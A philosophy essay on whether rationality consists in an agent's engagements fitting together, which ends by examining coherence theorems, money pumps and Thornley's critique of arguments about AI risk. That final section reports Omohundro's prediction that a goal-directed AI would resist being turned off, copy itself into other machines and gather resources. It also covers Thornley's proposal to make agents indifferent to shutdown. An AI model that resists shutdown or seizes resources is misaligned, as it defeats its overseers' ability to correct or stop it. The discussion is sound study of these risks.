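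## Rationality as the way an agent's engagements fit together

Even if no list of norms is complete, it doesn't follow that being rational consists in one's engagements making sense together. Anyone who holds that view needs to explain what "making sense together" is, and there is no standard account. But several philosophers have described an order in what people do without deriving it from norms on attitudes, and some of the most influential took the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe.

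### What "Why?" brings out

In *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source, and the man knows it. The people who live in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime. If we ask him why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he will say that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why he is doing that, he will say that he is poisoning the household. This gives us four descriptions:

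1. moving his arm up and down
2. operating the pump
3. filling the cistern
4. poisoning the household

Anscombe asks whether a man pumping poisoned water into a household's cistern is performing four actions or one, and answers that it is one. Moving his arm is operating the pump because his hand is on the handle. Operating the pump is filling the cistern because the pipe leads there, and filling the cistern is poisoning the household because the water is poisoned. Each later description includes more of the circumstances and answers the question "Why?" about the one before.

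Many other descriptions of the man are true. For example, he is wearing out the soles of his shoes, but if we asked him why, he would say that he hadn't noticed. For Anscombe, this answer shows that he isn't wearing them out intentionally. She also considers a man who knows about the poison but pumps only because it is his job. He fills the cistern intentionally, but he doesn't poison anyone intentionally, though Anscombe adds that this won't clear him of murder. His arm moves exactly as the other man's does, but his answers to "Why?" don't extend to poisoning anyone.

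Davidson explained an action by a belief and a desire that cause it. For Anscombe, the order that makes an action intelligible is in the action itself, and the agent knows this order without observing it. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, thinks this improves on Davidson because an act is the act it is only as the object of the agent's practical thought, but he objects that it still doesn't explain how the thought makes the agent's arm move. This objection is fair against a theory of action but weaker against a theory of rationality, which has to explain why an action makes sense, not what causes it.

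In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson builds on the form of the man's answers. If you ask a cook why she is chopping nuts, she may say "I'm making a salad". Thompson calls this a naive rationalisation, because it explains one thing she is doing by a larger thing she is doing. "Because I want to make a salad" is a sophisticated rationalisation, because it seems to mention a state of mind. Thompson thinks the naive kind is basic, unlike most philosophers since Davidson, who have thought the sophisticated kind is.

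The tense of the cook's answer matters. Unlike "she made a salad", "she was making a salad" can be true even if she never finished one, perhaps because the phone rang. So the chopping is explained by something still in progress, which might not succeed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reconstructs Thompson's argument using an imaginary community that has only naive rationalisations. A cook in this community is making a salad but hasn't reached the persimmons. She can say only that she is slicing persimmons because she is making a salad, and that she isn't slicing persimmons. To avoid such muddles, people there would start saying "I'm going to slice them", "I intend to" and "I want to", to show how far along they were. Thompson concludes that our own words "want" and "intend" also show how far along an action is, and do not name states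 that cause what we do.

The story shows that words like ours could have arisen in this way, but not that this is still their only use. Someone can want for twenty years to build a boat without ever starting, so there need not be any boatbuilding in progress for "want" to locate. The interlinking view doesn't depend on Thompson's conclusion. Its proponents can accept that Ruth's intention to sail is a state of mind, and claim only that its place in what she is doing makes it sensible or senseless.

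Candace Vogler's *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) turns the same structure into a theory of reasons. Vogler holds that whenever, or almost whenever, you have a reason to do something, one of your reasons is that it is a part of what you are doing or a step towards finishing it. To make a hazelnut and persimmon salad you chop the nuts, slice the persimmons, add watercress, toss it all with the dressing, and stop. Someone who goes on chopping nuts after the salad is finished is irrational, because the chopping no longer contributes to making it. Ruth's Saturday sanding is similar, except that her project will never be finished.

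Vogler accepts that people also have reasons of other kinds, but these are optional and depend on having steps and parts to organise. But Anscombe thinks the action as a whole must also have a point, something the agent can describe as desirable about it, or we won't understand it as an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she leaves this part of her theory incomplete and doesn't settle, for example, whether a point is the same thing as a reason.

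### Choices that are each permissible

Making a salad takes ten minutes, but most engagements take much longer, and people fit them around one another. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum argues that a theory of means and ends should begin with the pursuit of ends over time rather than with preferences or intentions at a moment.

His example is baking a cake. The baker turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat isn't a step in baking, but baking the cake still limits what he can do between steps. He can't go off to help a friend move house, or keep listening to the radio for so long that the eggs collapse. Yet he doesn't have to turn the radio off at any exact moment, because he hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be. One more second of music never ruins the cake,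 but if he always takes one more second, the cake never gets made.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure with more at stake. In Tenenbaum's version, a scientist attaches an electric shock device to a woman's body. She gets $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, and she can never turn it down. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart, if at all, so at each one she has an excellent reason to go on. But the highest settings are agony. If there are a thousand settings, she ends up with $100 million and would gladly give it all back to be rid of the device.

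Tenenbaum thinks the self-torturer's mistake lies in what she does with a thousand trades of money for slightly more pain, rather than in her preference for each trade. Her preferences do violate the ban on cyclical preferences. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. To remove the cycle while still preferring no shocks to agony, she would have to stop preferring the next setting at some point. But imagine someone whose back already hurts exactly as much as setting 400. She is offered $100,000, the only such offer she will ever get, to test a cosmetic that will raise the pain to the level of setting 401. It would be strange to call her irrational for accepting, and if it is reasonable to make the trade once, there is nothing wrong with preferring it.

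Tenenbaum's own explanation is that she has two ends, making money and living fairly free of pain, and neither specifies an exact amount. Over a wide range of settings, she may stop even though she would prefer to go one higher. She must stop somewhere in that range, but not at any particular setting. She can therefore be irrational over the whole period without being irrational at any moment in it.

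If that is right, norms on the attitudes a person has at one time can't identify what she did wrong. The persistence norm applies across time, but it helps only if she has already decided where to stop. Bratman's work suggests that she should plan to stop at a certain setting and keep to that plan. That is good advice. Tenenbaum agrees that people often need such policies, but he treats them as means to their ends, not as the source of a further requirement.

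Chrisoula Andreou suggests that the self-torturer may be irrational at particular moments. Someone halfway across a road is already crossing it, so perhaps someone who ends up ruining her life was already ruining it at setting 400. Tenenbaum answers that you can be crossing a road and never get across, but you weren't ruining your life if you stopped in time. Whether she was ruining her life at setting 400 therefore depends on what she did later. Andreou's suggestion also requires us to look beyond setting 400 to explain the fault, so it gives little support to the view that rationality reduces to a list of coherence norms.

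### Eggs in the lecture room

Not every engagement is a long action with steps and pauses. Matthias Haase, a critic of Tenenbaum, gives the example of being faithful to one's spouse. The wedding vow mentions death, but the couple aren't working towards it, and the hours when neither is thinking about the other aren't pauses in a task. What they do for each other makes sense as part of the marriage, but it is hard to see all of it as steps.

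Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) suggests that even when we know what an action is a step towards, we need to know its setting to understand it. MacIntyre imagines breaking six eggs into a bowl and adding flour and sugar while lecturing on Kant's ethics. He is following a recipe, and each egg is a step towards a cake, but we still don't understand what he is doing. We might if we learned that he had made a bet, or that the lecture was a demonstration about the nature of action.

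On MacIntyre's account, we make an act intelligible by placing it in a history. A man digging in his garden may be getting exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife. Preparing for winter belongs to the yearly routine of a household with a garden, and pleasing his wife belongs to the story of a marriage. To find out which story explains the digging, we can ask whether he would stop if he learned that his wife didn't care about the garden.

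Many of these histories involve what MacIntyre calls practices. A practice is a cooperative activity with its own standards, and with goods that people can get only by trying to meet those standards. Chess and farming are practices, but planting turnips is not. A child who plays chess only for the sweets she gets for winning has every reason to cheat. Once she cares about the goods of chess itself, such as a certain kind of analytical skill, she gains nothing by cheating.

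A practice can also give participants reasons to do things that don't help them win. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a squash player stops and calls a "let" because her opponent's head is between her racquet and the ball, even though she would win the point by hitting him.

MacIntyre also claims that a person's practices must fit into the story of a single life. The egg example shows only that an act can need more context than a recipe provides. Someone may be a good nurse and a good cellist without any story that connects the two. Vogler objects to ambitions of this kind in general. She thinks that if a theory requires every action to be informed by a large-scale conception of the good, its model of reason is something close to paranoia.

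David Velleman thinks that agents themselves need their actions to be intelligible. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops. Velleman thinks he stops because agents want to know what they are doing and to make sense to themselves. On this view, an intention is a kind of prediction about oneself, which comes true partly because one wants to understand what one does. Good reasons for an act are whatever would make it intelligible to the person doing it. Velleman first thought of the agent's desires as what makes an act intelligible. He later added the way one emotion naturally follows another in a story, and the agent's character, since she can stay in character as an actor does.

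Anscombe had considered and rejected the idea that intentions are predictions. Other readers doubt that people want to understand themselves as much as Velleman supposes. Velleman cites research on cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they do this without noticing and are disturbed to be told about it. People who come to make sense to themselves in this way don't understand themselves any better.

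The lecturer brings out how differently these authors understand fitting together. The verdicts in the last column are what their accounts seem to imply.

| Author | What fits with what | What makes it fit | Does breaking the eggs make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | One description of an act with the next | Each answers "Why?" about the one before, and the whole has a point | Only if he can say what is desirable about baking there |
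| Thompson | A part with the whole action in progress | The whole explains the part | Yes, he is making a cake |
| Vogler | A step with the end of the action | It leads there | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tenenbaum | What someone does over a period with all the ends she is pursuing | She does enough for each, and none defeats another | Yes, if he can finish both the cake and the lecture |
| MacIntyre | An act with practices and a life | It is an episode in a story | No, until we hear more of the story |
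| Velleman | An act with the agent's understanding of himself | He can explain it to himself | Yes, if it is in character |

The interlinking view can't simply adopt all of these. If it uses only steps and parts, the man who wants a saucer of mud for no reason counts as fully rational as he walks down to the river. If it also requires a point or a setting, it can explain why he puzzles us, but it needs an account of what counts as a point.

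### Means-end coherence as a special case

If the norms on the list are partial summaries of how engagements fit together, we should be able to recover them from that. Means-end coherence is the best candidate, and Ruth's sanding shows how the derivation might go:

1. Ruth is sanding the hull as part of getting her boat ready to sail to the wedding.
2. The sanding makes sense as part of that only while she can see herself as on the way to sailing.
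3. She believes that she will sail only if she now intends to buy the sealant, and she knows that she doesn't intend to.
4. So she can't see herself as on the way to sailing, and the sanding no longer makes sense as part of getting ready.
5. She can put this right by intending to buy the sealant, by giving up the crossing, or by discovering that she doesn't need the sealant after all.

These are also the ways to satisfy the wide-scope norm. The account gets the exceptions right too. The dentist's work still makes sense if he doesn't intend the pain, because the pain isn't a step in pulling the tooth. The student who doesn't yet intend to do her final paperwork is still on the way to her doctorate, because that step comes later.

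But the derivation assumes that it is a fault to carry on with something you yourself believe is making no progress. This is already close to means-end coherence, so the derivation doesn't explain the norm in non-normative terms. At best, it shows that the norm is one case of a wider demand, which is interesting only if the wider demand covers cases that the norm misses.

It does cover some. Suppose Ruth already has the sealant, and the hull needs about eight evenings of work in the next two weeks, depending on how rough a finish she will accept and how late she is willing to stay up. Each evening she correctly believes that she could skip tonight and still finish, and she skips it. Eventually she sees that it is too late, reconsiders, and gives up the crossing. She never believed that sailing depended on her intending to work that same evening, so she was never means-end incoherent. She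 needn't have broken any other norm in the table. Yet she let a plan she cared about fail, and she had no reason to.

The norm also covers some cases more easily than the wider demand does. Brunero describes a swimmer who decides to enter tomorrow's race. Registration is about to close, so he believes he must decide now to register, but he doesn't. He is means-end incoherent, but he hasn't done anything about the race yet, so he has no actions that could fail to fit together. Tenenbaum replies that if the swimmer has turned down a party to keep the day free, he has already begun to act on his decision. If he hasn't done even that, Tenenbaum suggests, the conflict may be only among his beliefs.

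The reply about the party works for most real intentions, since plans soon affect what else we do. The suggestion about beliefs is less promising, because it relies on the kind of cognitivism Brunero has already given us reason to doubt. Defenders of the interlinking view could count an intention as an engagement from the moment a person forms it, but they would then need means-end coherence as a basic rule for such cases and couldn't derive it from anything the swimmer was doing.

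### Is it only attitudes that fit together?

Risberg and Fogal agree that fitting together is more than not clashing, but they think that attitudes are what fit together. On their account, attitudes exert pressure on one another. If you intend to go for a run and believe that you must get out of bed to do it, these attitudes together support an intention to get up. You can estimate how strongly by imagining that you had excellent reasons for the intention to run and for the belief, and asking how much those reasons would support getting up. A set of attitudes is coherent to the extent that its members support one another and incoherent to the extent that they oppose one another, so it can be both to some degree.

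Pressure also has a direction, which a wide-scope norm leaves out. Suppose you intend to run, believe that this requires getting up, and intend to stay in bed. You could satisfy the norm by dropping any of the three. But it would be absurd to stop believing that runners have to get up *because* you intend to run and intend to stay in bed. Risberg and Fogal can explain why, since each intention, together with the belief, opposes the other intention, but the two intentions don't oppose the belief.

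They also use an example against accounts on which incoherent attitudes are guaranteed to fail in some way, as in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*. Someone intends to cause herself pain, believes she can do this only by causing someone else pain, and intends to do that too. These attitudes fit together well, but nothing guarantees that her belief is true or that she will carry out either intention. So we can't explain coherence as a guarantee of success, the way those accounts explain incoherence as a guarantee of failure.

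This helps the interlinking view up to a point, because it gives us a positive kind of fit that comes in degrees without mentioning engagements. But it doesn't obviously cover Ruth's case when she puts off the work, because her attitudes on any one evening may support one another well. They may even support staying in, since she is tired and correctly believes that one more evening won't matter.

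Risberg and Fogal also count unrelated attitudes as permissible, which raises a question for the interlinking view. Ruth may sing in a choir that has nothing to do with the boat or her sister, and she isn't less rational for that. So the interlinking view shouldn't require all of a person's engagements to support one another. It is more plausible if it requires only that each makes sense and that they don't defeat one another.

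### Delusions and cruel projects

Even this more modest demand seems too easy to meet. Imagine a man who believes that his neighbours are listening to his thoughts through the wall. He covers the wall with foil, keeps a log of every noise, sleeps in the kitchen, and has turned down a job that would have kept him at home. Each of these makes sense in light of the others. His life may be better organised than Ruth's, but he is far from fully rational. Risberg and Fogal make a similar point about coherence. They say that a committed conspiracy theorist's views on vaccines may support one another better than those of a teenager who gets most of his misinformation from TikTok, but be further from what the evidence supports.

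One reply is that keeping the log is an inquiry, but one that makes no sense, because the man could never discover from it that he was wrong. He records each creak as a sign that they are listening, and each silence as a sign that they have become more careful. This reply works well for him, but some deluded people don't inquire at all, such as a man who is simply certain that he is Napoleon and dresses accordingly.

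A defender could add that anyone with beliefs must answer to evidence, whatever they are engaged in. That seems true, and she can accept it more easily than someone who wants a list of coherence norms, because she never claimed that we could apply her standards just by looking at the form of someone's attitudes. But then the man who thinks he is Napoleon goes wrong because he fails to answer to the evidence, and the way his engagements fit together plays no part in the explanation.

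Vogler, Christine Korsgaard and MacIntyre differ on whether an agent's engagements can fit together if they are cruel. Anscombe's man could be poisoning a harmless family for their money, and his answers to "Why?" would fit together just as well. Vogler accepts this, as the title *Reasonably Vicious* suggests. Korsgaard hopes to avoid this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an act is fully someone's own only if it comes from a principle that is universal in form, and argues that this brings in much of Kant's ethics. MacIntyre thinks that people need justice, courage and honesty to get the goods of a practice, but he allows that some practices may be evil, though he isn't convinced that any are.

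I think — or rather, it is reasonable to think — that Vogler's is the best answer.

A murderer has done something terrible whether or not his thinking was muddled, and we can condemn him without showing that it was.

### To whom must it make sense?

Making sense means making sense to someone. Velleman holds that a person's engagements only have to make sense to her, but that test is too easy to pass. Davidson made sense to himself for some time in his neighbour's house by inventing one explanation after another for the furniture. Requiring her engagements to make sense to the people around her would make the test depend too much on who those people are. A chess player who gives up her queen to win the game baffles onlookers who don't play, through no fault of her own.

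A more careful answer is that what she does must make sense to anyone who knows enough about her engagements. The baffled spectators would understand the sacrifice if they learned chess. But knowledge may not be enough, because a foolish observer could know all about Ruth and see nothing odd in the Saturday sanding. If we require the observer to be sensible, the answer becomes circular, because it explains being rational by what would satisfy a rational observer.

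Vogler and Thompson can avoid the question of who must be able to see the point of an action, because chopping nuts is part of making a salad whoever is watching. But an account that uses only such relations can't explain what puzzles us about the mud or the eggs. Anscombe and MacIntyre can explain it because they require a point or a setting, but they then have to answer the question. One could answer that some things really are worth doing and that sensible people are those who can see this. That answer isn't circular, but it makes the interlinking view depend on a theory of what is worth doing.

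### If the relations can be named, can they be listed?

If we can name the relations that make engagements fit together, a defender of the list view can say that they form a short list. It might include being a step towards something, a part of it, a move in a practice, or an episode in a story, along with a norm against pursuing ends that defeat one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vogler even offers what she takes to be an exhaustive list of the forms that practical considerations can have.

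Naming a relation doesn't give us a schema, though, as we saw with evidence and belief. "Move in a practice" names a relation, but we have to know squash to tell whether stopping in the middle of a rally is one. A list of such names would be finite, but it wouldn't let us tell who is rational from the form of their attitudes. Such a list would refute the strict list view, but not the more general one, which allows any finite set of general norms.

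If we can't name the relations, the account risks explaining nothing, because "her engagements make sense together" would be another way of saying that she is rational. The usual defence is that we can explain particular cases without a general theory. We understand why a man takes the longer road when we hear that his brother died on the shorter one, and we don't need a theory of grief to do so. These are real explanations, but the interlinking view is a claim about what being rational consists in, and a collection of good explanations doesn't answer that question.

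Tenenbaum's theory is the most useful test because it puts engagements first and its principles are explicit. Tenenbaum claims that only two basic principles govern means and ends. A rational agent takes sufficient means to the ends she is pursuing, and when she realises that she can't achieve some of her ends together, she gives up at least one of them. On the face of it, this list is shorter than the one in the table, and it covers the self-torturer and the evenings that Ruth skips.

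The theory differs from the usual list in that its principles govern what people do over time and leave open what counts as an acceptable cake or enough evenings of work on the hull. A defender can reply that the agent's own standards settle that, so far as anything does. The theory is meant to cover only means and ends, so it doesn't imply that a wish for mud or indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

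Tenenbaum also thinks that following these principles isn't enough to be ideally rational, even about means and ends. He imagines two cowards looking for the Holy Grail, who learn that a murderous rabbit guards the way. One keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit, so he fails to take the means to his end. The other, whom Tenenbaum calls Shifter, immediately gives up the quest, as she does whenever pursuing something she wants turns out to be dangerous. She never breaks a principle, because she never keeps an end whose means frighten her. Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short, because being rational about means and ends includes being able to pursue whatever ends one has, and her fear limits that ability.

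Sarah Paul objects that such a limit can be a good thing, as when cowardice stops someone from robbing a bank. Tenenbaum compares it to his odd way of holding a pen, which prevents him from using a fountain pen. This would be lucky if he were allergic to the ink, but it would still limit how he can write. A norm against giving up an end out of fear, which a defender of the list might add to deal with Shifter, would also fault a climber who turns back below the summit because the weather frightens her. She may be acting sensibly, and we need to know something about mountains to distinguish her case from Shifter's.

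## What coherence theorems show about artificial agents

The list view is most exact in decision theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four norms on preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if she had given every outcome a number and were maximising the average. Some writers on AI use results like this to predict that capable artificial agents will satisfy the norms, because agents that don't will waste things they care about. These writers also expect agents that satisfy the norms to be dangerous.

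### Four axioms and a number for everything

The norms, usually called axioms, apply to preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. For any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she prefers X at least as much as Z.
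- **Continuity.** If she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.
- **Independence.** If she strictly prefers X to Y, she also strictly prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance p of Y, with Z otherwise.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as great as Y's. An option's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility u.

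We can find Ruth's utilities by asking her about gambles. Suppose she would rather sail to the wedding than take the ferry, and would rather take the ferry than stay at home. We give sailing a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between the ferry for certain and a gamble that lets her sail with probability p and otherwise keeps her at home. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the ferry has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace the ferry with that gamble wherever it appears, so a coin toss between the ferry and staying at home is worth the same to her as a 35 per cent chance of sailing. We can then compare any two lotteries by the chance of sailing that each is worth.

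These are the kind of schema the list view requires, since we can check them without knowing anything about boats. They also leave an agent free to want almost anything. For example, Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays can satisfy all four.

Completeness, unlike the other three axioms and most of the norms we have discussed, requires a person to have an attitude to every pair of lotteries, including pairs she will never think about. She can satisfy a ban on contradictory beliefs, for example, by having no beliefs on the subject. A defender of completeness can reply, as with Harman's worry about clutter, that most of the required preferences are implicit, but that is plausible only if there is a fact about what the person would prefer.

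### Three dollars poorer

The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave her worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) borrows an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Suppose he starts in San Francisco with ten dollars and will always pay the one-dollar taxi fare to a city he prefers to the one he is in.

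| Ride | Where he is afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | San Francisco | $10 |
| To Berkeley | Berkeley | $9 |
| To San Jose | San Jose | $8 |
| Back to San Francisco | San Francisco | $7 |

He is back where he began, but three dollars poorer. His strategy is dominated, which means another available strategy (staying put) was better in some respect he cares about and worse in none.

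Someone who can see all three rides coming may avoid losing money this way. Suppose the taxi drives off for good as soon as he refuses a ride. He knows that if he reached San Jose he would pay to go on to San Francisco, so if he left Berkeley he would end up in San Francisco with $7. He would rather stay in Berkeley with $9, so he takes the first ride and refuses the second, having spent a dollar on something he wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who know every offer in advance, and Johan Gustafsson argues for each of the four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

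Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also describes a money pump for people who violate independence. Most people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences. If u(1m) is greater than 0.9 × u(5m) + 0.1 × u(0), then halving both sides and adding 0.5 × u(0) shows that a 50 per cent chance of one million has a higher expected utility than a 45 per cent chance of five million.

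Someone with these preferences can be exploited with a switch and a coin toss. The switch starts at A, a certain million, and can be moved to B, a 90 per cent chance of five million. If the coin lands heads, she gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of one million and B gives her a 45 per cent chance of five million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back, so she has spent two pennies to leave it where it started. If the coin lands heads, she has wasted one penny.

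The corresponding argument for continuity is weaker because it doesn't involve a sure loss. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for a small gain will pay a penny to remove a risk of one in a thousand, one in a billion, or smaller. This may be foolish, but she gets something she wants each time she pays.

### From avoiding losses to dangerous machines

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the design described in von Neumann's economics, and would acquire drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. Omohundro (2008) applied this to a chess-playing robot. Unless its builders were very careful, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have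 to program in these behaviours, because they follow from having a goal. The robot would resist being turned off, for example, because it could not win games while off.

Put together with Yudkowsky's essay, the argument runs like this:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
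3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents like that will pursue goals in earnest, which usually involves gathering resources and resisting shutdown.
5. So, unless their goals happen to suit us, they will be dangerous.

Philosophers who use money pumps usually want to show that rational agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms. This argument predicts what artificial agents *will* do, so it needs a reason to expect them to comply. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's claims, objects that the theorem doesn't imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. It adds that real agents can be only approximately rational, as Omohundro accepts.

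Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much cleverer than we are, we may be unable to spot its circular choices, in which case it will look coherent to us. This gives us a reason to model such a machine as a maximiser when we guess what it will do, but not to think that its remaining lapses are harmless, since a rival machine might detect them.

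He also says that his examples aren't proofs. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

### An agent with gaps

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems writers on AI usually cite establishes the argument's first premise. The table is based on his account of these theorems.

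| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention losses |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | They don't mention losses either |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose credences break the probability rules will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain credences, not preferences |
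| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes completeness and transitivity |

Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited, but these arguments rest on their own assumptions. Thornley concentrates on the money pumps for completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness.

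Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which an agent prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither when one is slightly improved. Suppose an agent is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. She may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if we add a dollar to the egg. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one once we add a dollar to it. So the fact that an agent has to choose something, and sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other, does not show that her preferences are complete.

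Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar to pay, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. The pump for completeness gives her two choices:

1. She can take A, or give it up and move to the next choice.
2. If she gives up A, she can take B or A-minus.

She can give up A without going against any of her preferences, since B is still available and she doesn't prefer A to B. She can also take A-minus at the second choice, since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If she does both, she ends up with an egg and owes a dollar, when she could have had the egg for nothing.

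But she doesn't have to do both. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. Once she has given up A, this policy rules out A-minus, so she takes B. She loses nothing and never acts against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to B.

The policy never forces her to take something she likes less than another option on offer, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she reasons backwards from later choices. Suppose she turns down A and then faces B and C, where B is worse than A and she prefers B to C. To force her to take C, the policy would have to rule out B and allow C. But because her preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. Both later options were therefore worse than A, and an agent who could see this would have taken A. If she doesn't know what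 is coming, we can blame her losses on ignorance rather than on her preferences.

Small changes to the policy can leave the agent worse off. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in her preferences should trade only for things she strictly prefers to what she has. This stops her from swapping A for B and then B for A-minus. But suppose she can swap A for B and then B for A-plus, which is the egg with a dollar added. She refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer B to A, so she ends up with only the egg when she could have had the dollar too.

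Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given moment depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. It is therefore rational for her to take A-minus over B, whatever she turned down earlier. Since giving up A and then taking A-minus is irrational as a whole, giving up A must be the irrational step. He uses this to construct a case in which her preferences force her to lose.

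The principle is attractive because nobody can change the past. Someone who stays in a bad job because of the years she has already put into it makes a familiar mistake. But the principle also implies that we can ignore how a person came to face a choice when we judge what she does next, and on the interlinking view we can't. If a friend gave up the egg for the album, and then took the egg with the bill, we would ask what she had been doing, because only the album made sense of giving up the egg. The same problem came up with Tenenbaum's self-torturer.

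To predict that artificial agents will have complete preferences, we would have to assume that their choices never depend on what they have turned down. That assumption is false of any agent that follows Thornley's policy, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to follow it. Thornley therefore doesn't need to settle whether rationality requires separability.

### What the forum replied

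Some of the long discussion of Thornley's post was about its title. One commenter said that there clearly are theorems about coherence, and that Thornley might as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people can call the theorems what they like. He argued that on any definition of "coherence theorem", either the premise is false or it doesn't support the conclusion.

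Another reply is that critics attack the wrong theorem. *Things To Take Away From The Essay*, a review that Thornley quotes, holds that the theorems that matter are Wald's and Savage's, which derive an agent's probabilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take them as given. On this view, roughly, a system either acts as if it maximises expected utility or wastes resources.

This is a fair point about the probabilities, but it doesn't rescue completeness. Consider three ways to dress for a walk, scored by how comfortable they are:

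| Clothes | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 5 | 5 |
| Shirt | 0 | 8 |
| Coat with wet boots | 4 | 4 |

The coat scores higher than the coat with wet boots in any weather, so the second option is dominated, and no probability of rain makes it the best choice. The coat is best if the chance of rain is more than 3/8, and the shirt is best if it is less. Anyone who avoids dominated choices here therefore acts as if she had a probability for rain. But we started with scores that already rank a dry walk in a shirt against a wet walk in a coat, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no such ranking.

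Charlie Steiner made a more searching objection. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has gaps in its preferences and remembers the options it has turned down, but Steiner suggested that from the outside it will look as if it values equally the options it could not rank, especially after it has made many choices. Another commenter added that decision theory is only about behaviour. Thornley called Steiner's points great and said he was still working out what he thought of them.

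His answer to the point about behaviour is persuasive. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and we can expect it to stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. We can't predict whether it will stop without saying what its preferences are about. Once we have said that, we can sometimes detect gaps in its preferences from its behaviour. An agent might choose the egg with the bill on one day and the album on another, and still choose either when we take away the bill. We can make its preferences look complete by treating "A-minus after giving up A" as a different option from "A-minus", but Maurice used the same device to defend his travel plans.

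Others asked what drawbacks the policy has. An agent has to remember everything it has turned down, and it may have better uses for its memory. It also can't always turn things down, just as a sheep can't refuse to be eaten by a wolf. These are good reasons to doubt that preference gaps have no drawbacks. Complete preferences have a drawback too, because an agent has to work out how every pair of options compares. One commenter had challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously stupid. Another offered several, including a system that doesn't compare everything because doing so would take too many resources, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one that does nothing when it meets a situation unlike its training.

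Some said that Thornley was attacking a position nobody holds, since an AI could violate an axiom in some tiny matter that never comes up and still be as dangerous as before. He replied that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. I think he's right to deny this, or at least nobody in the discussion produced a theorem to show otherwise.

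In a 2024 post, Thornley proposed giving agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. The idea is that an agent with no preference between stopping sooner and stopping later has no reason to use resources to change when it stops.

### A utility function for twitching

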